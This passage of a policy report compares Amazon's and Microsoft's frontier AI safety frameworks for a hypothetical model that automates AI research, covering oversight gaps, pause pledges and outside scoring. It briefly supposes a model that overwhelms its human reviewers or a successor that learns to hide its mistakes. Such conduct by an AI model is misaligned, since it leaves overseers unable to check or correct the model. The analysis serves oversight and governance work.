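Refusals, content filters and protected weights keep a dangerous ability away from outsiders, but they would not stop an authorised engineer from using Model B to make the next training run more efficient.

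Things could still go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Model B could widen the gap by increasing the need for oversight while reducing how much takes place. If it proposed 400 changes to the training code each day and the staff could properly review 40, the other 360 would have to wait or go in unchecked. Each decision would also matter more if the next model were a bigger jump in capability. Some of Model B's methods might be too hard for people to follow, and the company might have kept fewer researchers to check them.

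Chan and colleagues also warn that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Model B can test whether a change makes a successor better at mathematics, but it is much harder to test whether the successor has become more honest or has learned to hide its mistakes.

Some of the listed safeguards would help. Amazon trains its models to behave as their designers intend, and a model that reliably did so would need less checking. But Stelling and colleagues point out that Amazon does not state the assumptions this depends on, including that the training succeeds. Microsoft monitors models in use and investigates serious incidents, which could reveal a fault in Model B's work, though probably after it had caused trouble.

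Amazon's most suitable measures are the employee controls in its security appendix. Amazon gives staff only the access their jobs require, separates teams' duties, watches for unusual access to code, and requires two people for some sensitive operations. It could apply the same rules to a model that does research. Model B might then be allowed to propose a training run but not approve it, and be denied access to the tests its successor must pass. Amazon does not say it would do this, and the arrangement would fail if the people approving Model B's proposals could not understand them.

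Stelling and colleagues use the term "assurance processes" for ways of producing positive evidence that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards are not enough. Such evidence usually supports one of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous ability, controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A developer could make the first claim for a weak model, but not for Model B, which by definition can automate the research. The developer of Model B would have to rely on the other two claims, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft says what evidence would be enough.

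Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could track whether AI was speeding up its safety teams as much as its other teams, and check past work to see how many errors human reviewers had missed. They would be especially concerned if AI systems made more high-stakes decisions while defects in the systems' work increased. A company could set a limit on that combination in advance and slow down when it reached the limit.

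### Microsoft's pause and Amazon's additional safeguards

If the usual safeguards failed, Amazon would not deploy Model B until it had found and applied "appropriate additional safeguards". These could include measures suited to research, such as human approval of every large training run. But the promise only restricts deployment, so a company content to keep Model B in-house could put off looking for them indefinitely.

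Microsoft's promise to pause development as well as deployment addresses internal use better than Amazon's framework does. In its unscored comparison of twelve policies, METR lists Microsoft but not Amazon among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, and lists both among the nine with conditions for halting deployment.

To keep the promise, Microsoft would have to stop using a model that might be more productive than any of its researchers, perhaps while a competitor carried on with a similar model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped similar pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now refer to what competitors do.

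Microsoft's pause clause contains no such condition, so as written it is firmer than those companies' current pledges. Competitors could still affect the outcome, because Microsoft may consider how much a model adds to tools already available. If a rival had released the weights of a model like Model B, Microsoft could give its own version a lower rating and conclude it had no reason to pause.

### When another company built the model

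Now suppose that OpenAI or Anthropic built Models A and B, and Microsoft and Amazon offered them on their clouds. Neither framework would require the host to rate the models, even if the host's own researchers used Model B to run their laboratory. The developer's policy would govern how the developer tested and released Model B, but the developer might know little about how the host's staff used it.

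This is probably the more realistic case. In 2026, Chan and colleagues quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of the strongest engineers he had met were "handing over almost all their coding to AI". They also cited Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of new code at Google, and reports that AI tools can do some of the work expected of junior AI researchers. These claims come from companies that sell such tools, and AI could write half the code without doing half the research. Still, the tools they describe are close to Model A. Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, struggled with basic research engineering, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 failed almost half the tasks on a difficult coding benchmark. If AI soon takes over much of the research at Amazon or Microsoft, another company's model may well be doing it.

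Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning closes a small part of this gap. If a hosted model took 10²⁶ operations to train, Microsoft would have to screen it after fine-tuning it with more than about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If Microsoft did not know the original figure, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴, ten times lower. It is sensible that the rule is stricter for a very large model when Microsoft does not know its training compute.

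But Microsoft could turn a hosted model into a capable researcher without any fine-tuning, by connecting it to the company's code, experiment software and chips. Microsoft screens for gains from new tools every six months, though only in models already within the framework's scope. The fine-tuning rule also refers to models that Microsoft itself fine-tunes, so a customer could heavily retrain a model on Microsoft's cloud without triggering it.

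Other rules apply to hosted models. For example, Microsoft's *model specific terms* restrict high-risk uses of Meta's Llama models and make customers responsible for certain legal claims against Meta. These terms govern how customers use a model and involve no testing of its capabilities. Microsoft's general AI governance programme covers both the models it develops and those it deploys, but only the frontier framework contains the autonomy levels and the promise to pause.

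Microsoft has shown that a host can do more, since the reviews by its joint board with OpenAI included finding out what a model was capable of. Microsoft's current framework gives this board no role.

There is a reasonable case for leaving most testing to the developer, which has the weights, knows how it trained the model, and can fix problems at the source. Repeating every test at every cloud provider would waste effort. But this reasoning doesn't cover the host's own use of the model, because only the host knows which decisions its researchers have handed over to it. Amazon and Microsoft could close that part of the gap by applying their frameworks to any model they use for frontier AI research, whoever built it.

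### How outside assessors scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment gave the two frameworks the same overall score. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the criteria for the first round of scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual judgements.

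| | Amazon | Microsoft, 2025 edition | Median of twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Risk identification | 11% | 7% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 28% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| Within treatment: security | 74% | 49% | 27.5% |
| Within treatment: safeguards against misuse | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Within treatment: assurance processes | 10% | 5% | 6% |

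Both companies did best on security and worst on assurance, though assurance matters more for automated AI research. Amazon had the highest security score of all twelve companies, partly because it gave nearly three pages of detail on its protections. Those protections would make Model B hard to steal, but would do little to reduce the risk from a successor that nobody had time to check.

The overall scores are weak evidence of how a company handles this category. Assurance processes make up 30% of the marks for mitigation measures, which are half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. A perfect assurance score would add only 3.75 percentage points to the total (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a company could rank well even if it offered almost nothing on Model B.

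Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy an unsafe model covers internal deployment. They also criticise both companies for listing general safeguards without saying which ones suit which risk, and note that a model good at cyberattacks may need different measures from one that automates AI research.

Both companies scored 25% for their policies on halting development, but for different reasons. Microsoft clearly promises to halt development but is vague about what would trigger it, while Amazon promises only to hold back deployment. METR's yes-or-no comparison captures this difference better than the equal scores do. For Model B in internal use, Microsoft's promise is considerably more useful, even with a vague trigger, because Amazon makes no promise that applies.

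Some of the scoring is questionable. Stelling and colleagues call Microsoft's advanced autonomy category "essentially AI R&D", although a model can reach its high level without any research ability. They also fault Amazon for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks, which its CBRN category includes. That mistake can't have mattered much, since raising Amazon's mark on that criterion from 25% to 50% would add only 1.25 points to its total.

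Stelling and colleagues acknowledge larger limits of their assessment. They assessed what the frameworks promise, not what the companies do, so a company with careful practices but a sparse framework would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. Their example is a company that scores well for defining thresholds but sets them too high. Amazon's requirement for full automation comes close to that example.

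Microsoft's score is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 edition no points for open-ended red teaming or for its method of modelling risks. Microsoft now describes both, so its 7% for risk identification would probably rise. Microsoft also no longer promises to repeat its deeper capability assessment every six months, but even a zero for evaluation frequency would lower its overall score by less than one point. Dropping that promise could matter more than the score suggests for a company using Model A or B internally.

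Other assessments contain less about these two companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises both frameworks' categories and responses in a table. The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their written policies, using 37 indicators and a panel of seven experts, but its nine companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft. Two of its recommendations would still apply to them. It advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and xAI to include AI research in its tests for dangerous capabilities.
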